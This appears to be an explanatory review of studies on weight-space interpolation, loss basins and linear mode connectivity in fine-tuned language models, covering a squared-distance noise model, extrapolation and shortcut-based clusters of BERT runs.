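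To measure the gain from interpolation, Qin and colleagues picked the best point on each line using one set of examples and scored it on another. On MNLI, that point reached 85.97% accuracy after 10,000 training steps, against 85.85% for the better endpoint. After 30,000 steps the figures were 87.36% and 87.29%, and after 50,000 steps they were 87.88% and 87.52%. So models between two runs on the same data can perform well, and even slightly better than the endpoints, without further training. Qin and colleagues also found that loss and accuracy generally moved together along these lines, so a dip in loss is less likely to reflect only lower confidence.

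Qin and colleagues found a weaker connection when they froze the language model and trained only small added modules, an older kind of adapter than LoRA. Performance dipped only slightly between two models trained with different data orders, but it dropped sharply between models trained from different random starting weights. They could still join the latter pairs by a curved path.

They also looked at pairs of datasets for the same task, such as MNLI and ANLI. Moving from the MNLI model to the ANLI model, accuracy on MNLI fell almost steadily while accuracy on ANLI rose, and neither dipped in the middle. The model lost the hard MNLI examples before the easy ones, and gained the easy ANLI examples before the hard ones. A model in the middle therefore has some of the ability of each end, but it is most likely to fail on the hard examples from both datasets. Gueta and colleagues' claim that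 a model between two similar ones can acquire the knowledge of both is only partly true here.

### What averaging away noise would predict

A simple calculation predicts that models between two runs will be better than the runs themselves. Suppose that fine-tuning aims at a point c in weight space, and that each run misses it by an error of length 1 that depends on the random order of the data:

θ₁ = c + e₁ and θ₂ = c + e₂

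If the errors are independent, they are almost exactly at right angles, like nearly any two random directions in weight space. The interpolated model is c + αe₁ + (1 − α)e₂, and by Pythagoras its squared distance from c is

α² + (1 − α)²

This is 1 at either end, 0.82 a tenth of the way along the line, and 0.5 at the midpoint. If the loss grows with squared distance from c, it is lowest at the midpoint. Moving toward the midpoint reduces only the part of the loss that comes from the errors. For example, if a model at c had a loss of 0.15 and each run's error added 0.01, the ends would have a loss of 0.16 and the midpoint 0.155.

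For a weighted average of k models, the squared distance from c is the sum of the squared shares, which is 1/k for the centroid. A point drawn uniformly from the hull has an average squared distance of 2/(k + 1), or 1/3 for five models. Every mixture is closer to c than any single run, so under this model the hull samples would always outperform the fine-tuned models. The observed 88% for MNLI is fairly close to this prediction, given that real runs differ in quality and the test set is finite.

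Independent errors would also explain other observations by Gueta and colleagues. They interpolated between the centroids of two groups of models and often found lower losses than between individual models. With five models per group, each centroid would have only a fifth of a single model's squared error. They also remark that fine-tuned models seem to lie on the boundary of the region, with better models inside. Independent errors of similar length would produce this arrangement even if the region had no real edge at that distance. Finally, they moved away from the centroid of the MNLI models in random directions. At the same distance as the fine-tuned models, the resulting models performed just as well, so the directions in which training runs happen to differ are not special.

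The calculation still assumes that the loss rises smoothly from a common centre over the distances involved, which is false for networks trained from separate random starts. The dip is therefore evidence that runs from one base model end up in the same bowl. But the calculation does not refer to a task or require the two runs to have learned different things. The hull is not a natural boundary for the bowl either. The hull of five models has four dimensions in a space of about 120 million, and equally good models would exist in almost every direction outside it.

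Huang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Trajectory Soup*, used a more general version of this model for runs of a language model with 7.9 billion weights. Their version allows the loss to rise more steeply in some directions than in others and divides the expected excess loss of an average of N runs into two parts:

excess loss = shared error + (run-to-run variation)/N

Averaging shrinks the error that differs between runs but not the error they all share. In one experiment, five separate branches continued training from the same saved version of the model, with changes to settings such as the data order, learning rate or optimizer. Saved versions were first averaged within a branch to remove short-term fluctuations, and interpolating between two of these averages lowered the loss further. This did not require fitting a new output layer.

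The theory also predicts that pairs with unrelated errors gain most, since errors that point the same way do not cancel. Pairs of branches with more similar main directions did tend to gain less from interpolation, with a correlation of −0.80. The gains were small. The best average score over many tests was 68.79 for a combination of two branches and 69.08 for five, with each extra branch adding less than the one before. These branches trained on a broad mixture of text rather than one narrow task, so the same kind of dip appears even when there is no particular task for a region to belong to.

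Run-to-run noise cannot be the whole explanation for pairs fine-tuned on different datasets, because their training aims at different points. Suppose the best points for two tasks are a distance d apart, and that there is no noise at all. A fraction t of the way from the first to the second, the losses on the two tasks are t²d² and (1 − t)²d², and their average is

(d²/2)[t² + (1 − t)²]

This has the same shape as the curve for noise and also halves at the midpoint, because a model between two specialised models does better on average than either one. We cannot tell the two causes apart from the average loss over several datasets, which is the measure Gueta and colleagues used at the task and general levels. The loss on one dataset alone is more informative, and in their additional tests it was often lowest between the ends as well. We would expect this if noise and distance both contribute.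 If the squared error of a run equals d², the best point for the first task is a third of the way towards the second model, even though the second task provides no information about the first.

The squared-distance model therefore accounts for most of what Gueta and colleagues saw between their models. Their finding that fine-tuned models surround better ones matters in practice, but it is not strong evidence for a region that stores a particular kind of knowledge. Noise is enough to explain the finding at the dataset level, and the benefits of compromise add to the effect of noise at the broader levels.

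### Small gains near the ends of a line

Kiss and colleagues tested whether it matters that the model at the other end of the line is trained. They trained 100 image classifiers on CIFAR-10 at each of several widths, grouped them into 50 pairs, and aligned each pair by putting the hidden units in matching order. They then moved each model a short way towards its partner, which for the widest networks was 10% of the distance. For comparison, they also moved models towards unaligned partners, towards random points as far away as the partner, and towards altered partners. They altered a partner by moving about half of its weights, chosen at random, to the opposite side of the first model's values. The table shows the average change in test accuracy, in percentage points, for networks 4, 8 and 16 times the usual width.

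| Direction of the step | 4× width | 8× width | 16× width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned partner | +0.053 | +0.118 | +0.181 |
| Unaligned partner | −0.041 | −0.041 | −0.073 |
| Random point | −0.009 | −0.012 | −0.002 |
| Altered partner | −0.081 | −0.094 | −0.077 |

Only a step towards an aligned, trained model helped, as the squared-distance model predicts. A step 10% of the way towards another run undoes part of the first run's error, which lowers the squared distance from the centre from 1 to 0.82. A step of the same size in a random direction leaves that error in place and adds a new one, which raises the squared distance to 1.02.

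However, the model is wrong about the rest of the line. It puts the best point in the middle, but accuracy in these experiments rose briefly and then dropped towards the midpoint. The classifiers started from separate random weights, and reordering their units probably did not remove the barrier completely. A barrier that rises slowly at first could explain the shape. For instance, if we add a penalty of 16α²(1 − α)² to the squared distance, the total is 1 at the ends, 0.95 a tenth of the way along and 1.5 at the midpoint. Fine-tuned models that share a base model would have a smaller penalty or none, so their best point could be nearer the middle.

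Kiss and colleagues ruled out some simpler explanations for the gain. Near an end of the interpolation path, the interpolated model's outputs are almost a constant multiple of the original model's outputs, but multiplying all outputs by a constant cannot change which class comes first. Adding random noise of a realistic size also did not reproduce the gain.

Kiss and colleagues also checked whether the interpolated model had picked up its partner's answers. In the widest networks, it corrected about 60 of the first model's mistakes on the 10,000 test images. On average, the partner classified 40.7 of these images correctly, but an unrelated third classifier got almost as many right, 39.3. When the interpolated model changed an answer, it usually switched to the first model's second choice. They therefore suggest that the partner sharpens the first model's decisions without transferring its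 own. A model can thus improve along the line with little sign that knowledge has moved to it from the other model.

### Newer language models scored on their own tasks

The strictest test for fine-tuned language models interpolates every layer, including the output, and scores the result on the task that both ends learned. Khan, R and P (2026) ran this test in *Altair-Nidhogg* on a model with 421 million weights that answers multiple-choice questions in a single pass. Their plain fine-tuned models all used the same 2,818 training examples and differed only in the random seed. Two of these models both scored 92.6% on 743 test questions, and the lowest-scoring of nine interpolated models between them scored 91.9%. The barrier is therefore 0.7 percentage points (95% interval 0.1 to 1.5), or about five questions. The lowest of nine scores tends to show a small dip even if the underlying accuracy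 is constant.

For another pair, the extra training data had taught the models to choose an option by its description even if its name was misleading. Two plain models scored 37% and 45% on a test of this skill, and the two specialists scored 82% and 86%. The score did not fall below 82% anywhere on the line between the specialists. Yet Khan and colleagues estimate that only about 3% of the squared length of the difference between a specialist and a plain model comes from the special training, and that the rest is noise from the seeds. Interpolation can preserve a skill like this because it shrinks the noise but keeps any part of the change that two runs share at full strength: αs + (1 − α)s = s.

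Reducing noise by averaging did not always clearly improve accuracy. Averages of two plain models scored 0.4 points higher than their members (interval −0.2 to 0.9), while averages of two specialists scored 1.1 points higher (interval 0.6 to 1.7). Noise can apparently make up most of a difference in weight space and still reduce accuracy only slightly, if most of the noise lies in directions that hardly affect the answers.

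The line from the starting model to a plain fine-tuned one gives a rough check on the assumption that loss grows with squared distance. Under that assumption, moving halfway should remove three quarters of the excess loss. Accuracy rose from 72.9% at the start to 89.6% halfway and 92.6% at the end, so the first half brought 85% of the improvement. Accuracy and loss need not change in proportion, but the larger gain in the first half is consistent with the assumption.

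In *Task Vector Descent*, Baumann, Hübotter and colleagues (2026) examined the same kind of line in larger models that generate text. They fine-tuned SmolLM2-1.7B-Instruct on mathematics problems and interpolated between the starting model and each version saved during training. Accuracy on GSM8K remained well-behaved along these lines, even after extended fine-tuning. But they found severe barriers when they interpolated between Qwen2.5 base models and their Qwen2.5-Coder descendants, which had gone through continued pretraining on code.

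## How far the low-loss region extends and what shape it has

Gueta and colleagues looked for the edge of the region by extending the lines between pairs of fine-tuned models past both ends. They took ten logarithmic steps in each direction, raising α from 1 to 32 and lowering it from 0 to −31. The loss soon became high, whether the two models were fine-tuned on the same dataset, on different datasets for the same task, or on different tasks. They described the region as a flat base with steep cliffs and concluded that fine-tuned models lie near the edge of a small, bounded basin.

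A smooth bowl would look much the same at steps of this size. In the squared-distance model, the squared distance from the common centre, α² + (1 − α)², is 1 at either fine-tuned model, 5 at α = 2 and 1,985 at α = 32. Suppose again that the loss is 0.15 at the centre and that each run's error adds 0.01. The loss would then be 0.20 at α = 2 and would reach 1.10, roughly the loss from guessing among three labels, at about α = 7.4. It could not go much higher, because the new output layer can always do about as well as guessing. Between α = −1 and α = 2, the loss would be at most 0.05 above its value at the centre, out of a possible rise of about 0.95. On an axis from −31 to 32, this bowl would seem to have a flat floor and steep sides.

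The extrapolation test therefore shows that the region is bounded along these lines, but not that it ends near the fine-tuned models. Testing that would require many points between α = 1 and α = 2, and only the first one or two of the ten steps fall in that range.

### Away from the centroid

Random moves from the centroid of the MNLI models do not hurt performance up to the distance of the fine-tuned models, but Gueta and colleagues found that performance dropped clearly beyond it. The squared-distance model also predicts this if the loss rises equally fast in random directions. With five models, the centroid has a squared error of 1/5, and each fine-tuned model lies at a squared distance of 4/5 from it. A random step of the same length gives a total squared error of 1/5 + 4/5 = 1, the same as a fine-tuned model. A step twice as long has four times the squared distance, so the total is 1/5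 + 16/5 = 3.4.

Nearly all of these random steps lead out of the convex hull, so the hull cannot mark the region's edge. Any point in the hull of n models can be written as

θ₁ + α₂(θ₂ − θ₁) + … + αₙ(θₙ − θ₁)

so the hull extends in at most n − 1 directions. With only five models, it has no volume in weight space, just as a flat triangle has none in a room. A hull with any volume would need more than 120 million models.

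The hull of the first five runs would not contain a sixth model fine-tuned on the same data. In the squared-distance model, the sixth run's squared distance from the nearest point in the hull is 1 + 1/5, which is greater than its squared distance from the centre. The hull is convenient to test, but the region must be much larger than the hull to include the other models that fine-tuning on MNLI can produce.

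Moving from the centroid towards the origin, where every weight is zero, kept performance close to that of the fine-tuned models even at distances where random moves failed. Gueta and colleagues did not expect this and could not explain it. One possible reason is that the move changes the weights little in relative terms. It multiplies them all by the same factor, and pretraining has already taken them much farther from the origin than fine-tuning takes them from the base model. If the base model's weights were 50 times as long as a task vector, moving three task-vector lengths towards the origin would shrink each weight by only 6%. RoBERTa also rescales its hidden values in every layer, which would cancel much of a uniform shrinkage, and the new output layer could compensate for some of the rest. The move must fail eventually, because a network whose weights are all zero gives the same output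 for every input. Still, the region extends farther in this direction than in random ones, so it is evidently not a ball.

Gueta and colleagues repeated the test with the centroid of models fine-tuned on many datasets. Models moved a short distance from this centroid in random directions did better on a given dataset than models fine-tuned on other datasets, but models moved farther did worse than those fine-tuned models. The model fine-tuned on the dataset itself did best. A broad region of fairly good models therefore surrounds the centroid.

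### Random, worst and fine-tuning directions

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, examined the surroundings of much larger models, mainly Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and a Mistral model with 8 billion weights. They used versions trained to follow instructions and tested general knowledge, mathematics, programming and the refusal of harmful requests. Each answer counted as right or wrong. From a model with weights θ, they moved to θ + αδ and chose the direction δ in three ways:

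| Direction | Definition of δ |
|---|---|
| Random | δ drawn from N(0, I), so each weight gets independent noise with standard deviation 1 |
| Worst | the δ that maximises L(θ + αδ), subject to ‖δ‖² = d |
| Fine-tuning | √d · (θ(fine-tuned) − θ) / ‖θ(fine-tuned) − θ‖ |

L is the score rescaled to run from 0 to 1 and reversed, so that a higher score gives a lower L, and d is the number of weights. All three directions have a length of about √d, so a given α moves the weights about the same distance in each, and α is the typical change per weight.

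In random directions, performance stayed flat and then collapsed. For Qwen2.5-7B, the mathematics score stayed at 0.84 and the general knowledge score at 0.76 up to α = 0.0015. The programming score fell from 0.88 to 0.80 at α = 0.003, to 0.45 at 0.005 and to zero at 0.006. Chen and colleagues also looked for the worst direction by using gradients to raise the loss. In that direction, every ability collapsed at the smallest step they plotted.

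Fine-tuning directions fell in between. The direction from Qwen2.5-7B to an official version trained further on data similar to the original training data looked much like a random one. The direction produced by fine-tuning on Alpaca, a set of instructions and answers that differed more from the original data, had a narrower flat part and steeper sides.

A model can be flat in nearly every direction and still have a cliff in one because random noise spreads over so many weights. With a standard deviation of σ = 0.003 per weight and 7 billion weights, its total length is σ√d, or about 251. Chen and colleagues adapted a theorem that limits the harm from a move in any direction. If a model's average score under such noise is p, then after a move of length D its average score under the same noise is at least

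Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − D/σ)

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. For p = 0.9 and D = 0.01, this guarantees a score of only 0.02. The theorem thus rules out a collapse only for moves thousands of times shorter than the random ones that the model tolerates. Even a light round of fine-tuning on Alpaca covered a distance of 0.25, so the guarantee is too weak to explain why ordinary fine-tuning preserves earlier abilities.

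To check that the random directions they had plotted were typical, Chen and colleagues estimated how many directions leave the refusal score of Qwen2.5-7B at its best value. They used a sample of 100,000 and the Clopper–Pearson method. If x of n sampled directions pass, the lower bound on the true share is the value p for which

P(X ≥ x | p) = γ/2

where X is the number of passes one would get by chance and γ = 0.01 is the permitted error rate. With 99% confidence, more than 90% of directions pass at a noise level of 0.01, and more than 65% at 0.02.

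These noise levels are doubtful. The programming score already fell to zero at 0.006, and the paper reports what seems to be the same basin size as both 0.003 and 0.03. The 0.01 may therefore correspond to 0.001 on the scale of the other results. The bound also applies only to directions drawn at random. A particular fine-tuning run could move in one of the remaining 10% of directions, which certainly include the worst one.

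### Larger models and the position of fine-tuned ones

Chen and colleagues compared six Qwen2.5 models and found that the flat area is wider in larger models. The smallest model, with 0.5 billion weights, had no clear flat area, and its performance changed smoothly. The largest, with 32 billion weights, had a flat area nearly twice as wide as that of the 7-billion-weight model.

This may explain why fine-tuned models seemed to lie at the edge of the region in one study and well inside it in the other. RoBERTa-base began to fail when random moves exceeded the distance from the centroid to a fine-tuned model. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B on Alpaca at the higher of two learning rates moved its weights a distance of 3.1, about one eightieth of the 251 that Chen and colleagues took as the basin's size. But the two studies also differ in how long they trained models and how they scored them, so size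 is only one possible reason.

Other forms of post-training move the weights much farther. The official further-trained version of Qwen2.5-7B lies 152 from the original. A version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on the outputs of a DeepSeek model lies 359 from its starting point. This is more than 251, although Chen and colleagues conclude that all common fine-tuning stays inside the basin. Distance alone does not show whether such a model has left the region, because the tolerable distance depends so much on direction.

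### Why the floor looks flat

The flat floors appear when each answer is scored as right or wrong. When Chen and colleagues used a score based on the probability of the correct answer, the landscape was smooth. For example, suppose a model is choosing between two answers and noise lowers the probability of the right one from 90% to 60%. The cross-entropy rises from 0.11 to 0.51, but the answer still counts as right until that probability falls below 50%.

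Chen and colleagues argue that this threshold does not fully explain the flat scores, because noise inside the basin often changed the wording of an answer but not its substance. If the threshold were the full explanation, the model would have kept choosing the same words, only by a smaller margin. The model can still change while its score stays flat, and flat regions in right-or-wrong scores cannot be compared directly with the losses that Gueta and colleagues measured.

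A smaller experiment shows the shape of the loss. Chen and colleagues trained a language model with 127 million weights, about the size of RoBERTa-base, and measured its loss on web text after adding random noise to its weights. They also trained a version with noise added during training, to make it more tolerant of noise. The third column of the table shows what the ordinary model's loss would be if it kept rising with the square of the noise level, as it does up to 0.010.

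| Noise per weight | Ordinary training | Squared-distance prediction | Training with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.05 | 3.05 | 3.11 |
| 0.005 | 3.07 | 3.07 | 3.11 |
| 0.010 | 3.13 | 3.13 | 3.13 |
| 0.015 | 3.29 | 3.23 | 3.15 |
| 0.020 | 3.68 | 3.37 | 3.19 |
| 0.025 | 4.62 | 3.55 | 3.26 |
| 0.030 | 6.08 | 3.77 | 3.36 |
| 0.035 | 7.41 | 4.03 | 3.52 |

The squared-distance model predicts the rise in loss well near the trained model but underestimates it farther out. At a noise level of 0.030, the loss has risen by 3.03, about four times the predicted 0.72. The sides of the region are therefore steeper than those of a quadratic bowl, and some of the steepness Gueta and colleagues saw may be real rather than an effect of their large steps.

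Training with noise made the region much wider but slightly raised the loss at the start. The versions trained with and without noise had the same architecture and training data, so the width of a region depends on the training method as well as on what the model has learned. The version trained with noise also lost less of its earlier ability during later fine-tuning.

### A shared subspace

Fine-tuned models could also lie close to a low-dimensional subspace, a flat set that contains the entire straight line through any two of its points. Gueta and colleagues took the failure of extrapolation as evidence that the regions they found were small basins, not subspaces. But in *The Universal Weight Subspace Hypothesis*, Kaushik, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) argued that networks with the same architecture converge on a shared subspace in each layer, largely regardless of their task or starting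 weights.

Their method compares the same layer across many models. It subtracts an average μ from each model's weight matrix W, then uses singular value decomposition to find the directions in which the matrices vary most. It keeps the top r directions as the columns of a matrix U and discards the rest. If they compress only one side of the weight matrix, the approximation is

Ŵ = μ + UUᵀ(W − μ)

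Kaushik and colleagues applied this to 500 LoRA adapters for Mistral-7B, each trained on a different task, and found most of the information in 16 or fewer directions per layer. They also analysed about 500 vision transformers, a type of image classifier, from a public repository. Projecting models from this collection onto 16 directions lowered their average accuracy from 94.4% to 94.1%. For five models from outside the collection, average accuracy fell from 91.3% to 87.8%.

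The sixteen directions run along one side of a weight matrix, so describing a model takes more than 16 numbers. If the matrix has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns and the method compresses only one side, each model needs 16 × 1,000 = 16,000 coefficients for that layer. If the method compresses both sides to 16, each model needs 16 × 16 = 256.

The subspace contains much, but not all, of what new tasks need. Kaushik and colleagues fixed its directions and trained only the coefficients for new tasks. A vision transformer with about 10,000 trainable coefficients reached 90.1% accuracy on CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, while training all 86 million weights gave 92.8%. On a set of flower photographs, the figures were 90.1% and 98.8%, so the restricted model made about eight times as many errors.

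The word "universal" is harder to justify. In a Hacker News thread, *The universal weight subspace hypothesis* (lukeplato, 2025), the commenter modeless objected that the 500 vision transformers seem to be fine-tuned from a single base model. A forum comment is weak evidence about where the models came from, but the objection is consistent with how the method works. The algorithm requires aligned weights and has no step that puts hidden units in matching order. Transformers trained from separate random starts would generally order their units differently, so the algorithm would be less likely to find a shared subspace among them. Kaushik and colleagues note that their theory does not prove universality and that its link to weights best fits models with a common pretrained starting point.

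They do have some evidence from networks that did not share a starting point. Nine ResNet-50 image classifiers trained from scratch on different datasets averaged 77.9% accuracy on held-out tasks when reconstructed from a shared subspace, compared with 81.0% for the original models. However, nine is a small sample, and it scored low on their own measure of how reliable a collection of models is for this purpose. Such classifiers may also be a special case, because their design favours small local patterns, such as edges, whatever the data.

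The subspace and the basin can both exist, because the subspace describes where training tends to take models and the basin describes where good models can be found. Projecting a model onto the subspace removes the part that lies outside it, which does fairly little harm, as does adding moderate random noise. This does not show that models outside the subspace are bad or that every model inside it is good. Any flat set that contains two fine-tuned models also contains the whole line through them, and loss eventually becomes high along that line.

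| Shape | Dimensions | Bounded? | Contains the next run on the same data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bowl or basin | As many as weight space | Yes, but much narrower in some directions | Usually, if training starts from the same base model |
| Hull of n models | At most n − 1 | Yes | Almost never |
| Shared subspace | Far fewer than weight space | No | Approximately |

The bowl fits the loss measurements best, provided its sides can be steeper than a parabola's and its width can differ greatly between directions. The hull is a small part of the bowl's interior, and the subspace may describe the part of the bowl that training usually reaches.

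### Extrapolation that improves a model

Moving past the end of a line does not always make a model worse. Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Extrapolation Expedites Alignment*, started with a model θ₀ that had learned from example answers, and a version θ₁ with further training on human preferences between answers. They then continued in the same direction without more training:

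θ₂ = θ₁ + β(θ₁ − θ₀)

with β between 0.1 and 0.5. They tested 12 public models with 1.8 to 70 billion weights. A language model judged the answers against those of GPT-4, with a correction for length, and the share of wins rose for every model, by 0.3 to 4.5 percentage points.

Extrapolation helped more when the original training had been short. It raised the win rate from 12.9% to 21.3% for a model trained on 20% of the preference data, and from 17.3% to 20.2% for a model trained on all of it. But with 40% of the data the gain was only 2 points, and higher learning rates or more passes through the data also reduced the benefit. Zheng and colleagues suspect that longer training also makes the model's answers longer, and that extrapolation amplifies this tendency.

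These improvements are consistent with a bounded bowl. Suppose that training moves a model straight towards the best point but stops after covering a fraction f of the distance. The best additional step is then

β = 1/f − 1

which is 0.5 if training covered two thirds of the way. A longer step would overshoot, and a much longer one would climb the far side of the bowl. Two finished runs on the same data are in a different position, because the line between them runs across the bowl and not towards its centre. Even a modest extrapolation, with α = 1.5, raises the squared distance from 1 to 2.5.

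Zheng and colleagues found that pairs of separately trained models gained nothing from extrapolation, and that a pair from different base models collapsed. Extrapolating from the base model Mistral-7B through its instruction-tuned version also made the answers worse, but *Extrapolation Merging* (2025) reports improvements from extrapolation at the same stage of training. Its method first selects the two best saved versions, whereas Zheng and colleagues tried a single pair and judged it by human preference, which that stage does not directly train. Whether extrapolation helps therefore seems to depend on when training stops and how the model is evaluated, as well as on the type of training.

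Reinforcement learning on problems with automatically checkable answers may be especially suitable for extrapolation. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models*, fitted a straight line to the value of each weight over the course of training. They measured how well the line fitted with R², which is 1 if the weight changes at a steady rate. R² exceeded 0.7 for more than 70% of the weights in reinforcement learning, but centred on about 0.4 in ordinary fine-tuning on example answers. The pattern held for several training algorithms and for models with 1.5 to 32 billion weights.

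Wang and colleagues attribute this to noise in the training signal. When a final answer is correct, training rewards every step that led to it, including the bad ones, so individual updates are unreliable. Over many updates the errors largely cancel, while the direction the updates share accumulates. They matched the results of standard reinforcement learning 6.1 times as fast by extrapolating the weights and periodically returning to real training.

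*You Only Need Minimal RLVR Training* (2026) describes the path even more simply. For each weight matrix, the method finds the single direction v that best describes the changes so far, fits a straight line to the position c along v over training steps, and predicts the weights at a later step T as W₀ + c(T)v. This forecast relies on v remaining useful at later steps. Wang and colleagues' method periodically returns to real training, which can correct the direction before the errors grow too large.

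## Runs on the same data that end in separate regions

Gueta and colleagues found no barrier, on average, between models fine-tuned on the same dataset. In *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (2022), Juneja, Bansal and colleagues examined far more pairs and found large barriers between some. They used BERT-base, an older language model with the same design as RoBERTa-base, and three datasets: MNLI, QQP (pairs of questions from Quora, labelled by whether they mean the same thing) and CoLA (sentences labelled by whether they are grammatical).

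They took 100 models that McCoy and colleagues had fine-tuned on MNLI, and fine-tuned another 100 on QQP and 48 on CoLA. Runs on the same dataset differed only in their random seed. For MNLI and QQP, the seed set the order of the data and the starting weights of the output layer. For CoLA, it apparently set only the order of the data.

### Tests that expose shortcuts

A model can do well on MNLI without understanding how sentence structure affects meaning. "The dog scared the cat" implies "The cat was scared by the dog" but not "The dog was scared by the cat", so a model that answers yes whenever two sentences share their main words gets the second pair wrong. McCoy and colleagues built HANS, a set of sentence pairs on which shortcuts like this fail. Juneja and colleagues mainly used the pairs for which the correct answer is no, so a model that always follows the shortcut scores zero and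 random guessing scores 50%.

PAWS does something similar for QQP by rearranging the words of a question. For example, "Can a dog outrun a horse?" and "Can a horse outrun a dog?" contain the same words but have different meanings.

Juneja and colleagues picked the five MNLI models that did best on the word-overlap part of HANS and the five that did worst, then measured the loss on ordinary MNLI examples along the lines between them. The best models were well connected to each other, and so were the worst. A barrier usually separated a good model from a bad one, and accuracy on ordinary examples dropped there too. The order of the hidden units does not seem to be the cause. Juneja and colleagues applied the matching methods of Ainsworth and colleagues to BERT's attention heads and found the units already in matching order.

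### The convexity gap

To group all 100 models, Juneja and colleagues needed a measure of how separate two models are. They defined the convexity gap, which is the largest barrier on any stretch of the line between the models:

CG(θ₁, θ₂) = max over β and γ of BH(γθ₁ + (1 − γ)θ₂, βθ₁ + (1 − β)θ₂)

BH is the barrier computed with Entezari's formula, and β and γ, both between 0 and 1, mark the ends of the stretch. Suppose the loss at five evenly spaced points on a line is 0.50, 0.40, 0.48, 0.40 and 0.50. The barrier between the ends of the line is zero because the loss never rises above 0.50. But the loss over the middle half of the line rises from 0.40 to 0.48 and falls back to 0.40, so the convexity gap is 0.08.

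This shape is likely when two models lie in separate bowls. Averaging out noise makes the loss dip before it climbs the ridge, so the ordinary barrier measure can miss the ridge. In the MNLI experiment, a model's position relative to the two groups correlated with its HANS score at 0.49 in absolute value when barrier height defined the groups. When the convexity gap defined them, the correlation was still 0.65 after Juneja and colleagues halved the number of test examples, and it was stronger with all of them.

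Straight-line distance also produced clear groups that predicted HANS scores well, although Gueta and colleagues had found that it did not separate datasets. Straight-line distance may not work in general, since *The Butterfly Effect* (Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues, 2025) found little or no correlation between distance and barriers in fine-tuned language models.

Juneja and colleagues call a convex set an ε-convex basin if the loss at any weighted average of its points is at most ε above the same weighted average of their losses. The convexity gap between two points in such a basin cannot exceed ε, because every stretch of the line between them is also in the basin. However, small gaps between pairs of models do not guarantee that their convex hull is such a basin. On planes through three models in weight space, Juneja and colleagues found that the loss rose in the middle of the triangle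 even when all three models came from the same group, though the rise was smaller than for mixed groups.

### What the groups had in common

Juneja and colleagues applied spectral clustering to the convexity gaps and obtained two groups of models for each dataset. The smaller group had 12 of the 100 models on MNLI and a single model on CoLA. The table shows average scores. F1 runs from 0 to 100, and the Matthews correlation is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect answers.

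| Training data | Test | Larger group | Smaller group |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | Ordinary MNLI, accuracy | 84.4% | 83.9% |
| MNLI | HANS word overlap, accuracy | 30.1% | 9.6% |
| QQP | Ordinary QQP, F1 | 87.9 | 87.2 |
| QQP | PAWS, F1 | 43.6 | 42.4 |
| CoLA | Sentences from the same sources, Matthews | 0.601 | 0.600 |
| CoLA | Sentences from other sources, Matthews | 0.537 | 0.576 |

On MNLI, both groups did worse than guessing on the HANS pairs, so both relied on word overlap, but the smaller group relied on it much more. All 12 of its models scored below about 16%. The larger group's scores had a standard deviation of 11 percentage points, so if they were roughly bell-shaped, about a tenth of its models would also have scored below 16%. In that case, a low score alone would not show which group a model belongs to.

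Juneja and colleagues describe the larger group as aware of syntax and the smaller one as treating a sentence as an unordered bag of words. They base this partly on another section of HANS, which tests whether a model wrongly infers a complete phrase or clause from the sentence containing it, such as "The dog barked" from "If the dog barked, the cat ran". Models in the larger group made this mistake more often, which suggests that they had at least detected the clause. But a model that relied only on word overlap would make the same mistake, so the bag-of-words description does not fully explain why the smaller group did better.

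The smaller group may simply be worse at the task. Measured in standard deviations of the larger group, the average gap was wider on ordinary MNLI (2.5) than on HANS word overlap (1.9). The clause test is the best evidence against this explanation, because models that did better on it tended to do worse on ordinary MNLI. The explanation is harder to rule out for QQP, where the groups were 7 standard deviations apart on ordinary questions and only 2.4 on PAWS. Juneja and colleagues accept that reliance on word overlap may not be the right description of the difference there. The isolated CoLA model did better than all the others on sentences from new sources, so leaving the main region can be an improvement, although the evidence comes from only one model.

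Group membership predicted HANS scores much better than sharpness, which is how far the loss can rise within a tiny box around a model's weights. Researchers have long debated whether less sharp models generalise better. Here, the separation between the groups is not just a result of the loss rising more steeply around the models that rely on shortcuts.

### Runs that become trapped

Juneja and colleagues grouped the QQP models at three stages of fine-tuning to test whether those in the smaller group only needed more training. Some models near the boundary of the smaller group drifted towards the larger one. Those nearer its centre moved even closer to the centre, so more training of the same kind would probably not have moved them out of the group. It may therefore be possible to predict early in a run which shortcut the finished model will use.

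A run can also become confined to a region without a barrier in the loss. *Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2025) reports that when a low-loss straight line connects two image classifiers, the loss can still curve more sharply at some points along the line than at others. Random noise in training tends to push a network away from sharply curved areas, so a run may stay near its own end of the line even though the loss stays low along it.

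### One region or several

Gueta and colleagues mention these results but say that the regions they observed are unique to each dataset or task. Some later work treats their view as settled. *System 1&2 Synergy via Dynamic Model Interpolation* (2026) states as a theorem that all models fine-tuned from one base model stay in the same basin, and credits the theorem to Neyshabur and colleagues, whose evidence came from experiments on image models.

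The simplest explanation for the disagreement is that Gueta and colleagues used RoBERTa and not BERT. This could explain why they found no separate groups, but it does not explain why they found no barriers. When Juneja and colleagues also fine-tuned RoBERTa on MNLI, the models did not form clear groups, but the convexity gaps between them were about as large as those between the BERT models.

RoBERTa was pretrained for longer than BERT, which Juneja and colleagues suggest may have helped. Kwok and colleagues found that more pretraining can have the opposite effect. They fine-tuned two copies of a model on the same data in the same order, but slightly changed the weights of one copy at a chosen point in training, sometimes by more than ordinary training noise would. They started from versions of BERT with 20,000, 200,000 and 2 million steps of pretraining. On two inference datasets, QNLI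 and RTE, the version with the most pretraining produced the largest barriers.

Gueta and colleagues could also have missed a second region by chance, because they drew lines between only five MNLI models. If 12% of runs end up in a smaller group, as with BERT, the probability that all five are in the larger group is 0.88⁵, or 53%. Even if one of the five were in the smaller group, averaging the lines could hide the barrier. Four of the ten lines would cross between groups, and if those rose by 0.01 in the middle while the other six dipped by 0.01, the average would dip by 0.002. Qin and colleagues' finding that T5 models are connected has the same weakness, since with a similar split there is about a 50% chance that none of their three pairs would cross between groups.

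The earlier clustering test does not settle whether runs on the same data end in separate regions either. Its 20 MNLI models would have a 92% chance of including at least one from a 12% minority, but Gueta and colleagues set the number of clusters to one per dataset. Two groups of MNLI models could differ from each other and still be more alike than either is to models trained on film reviews.

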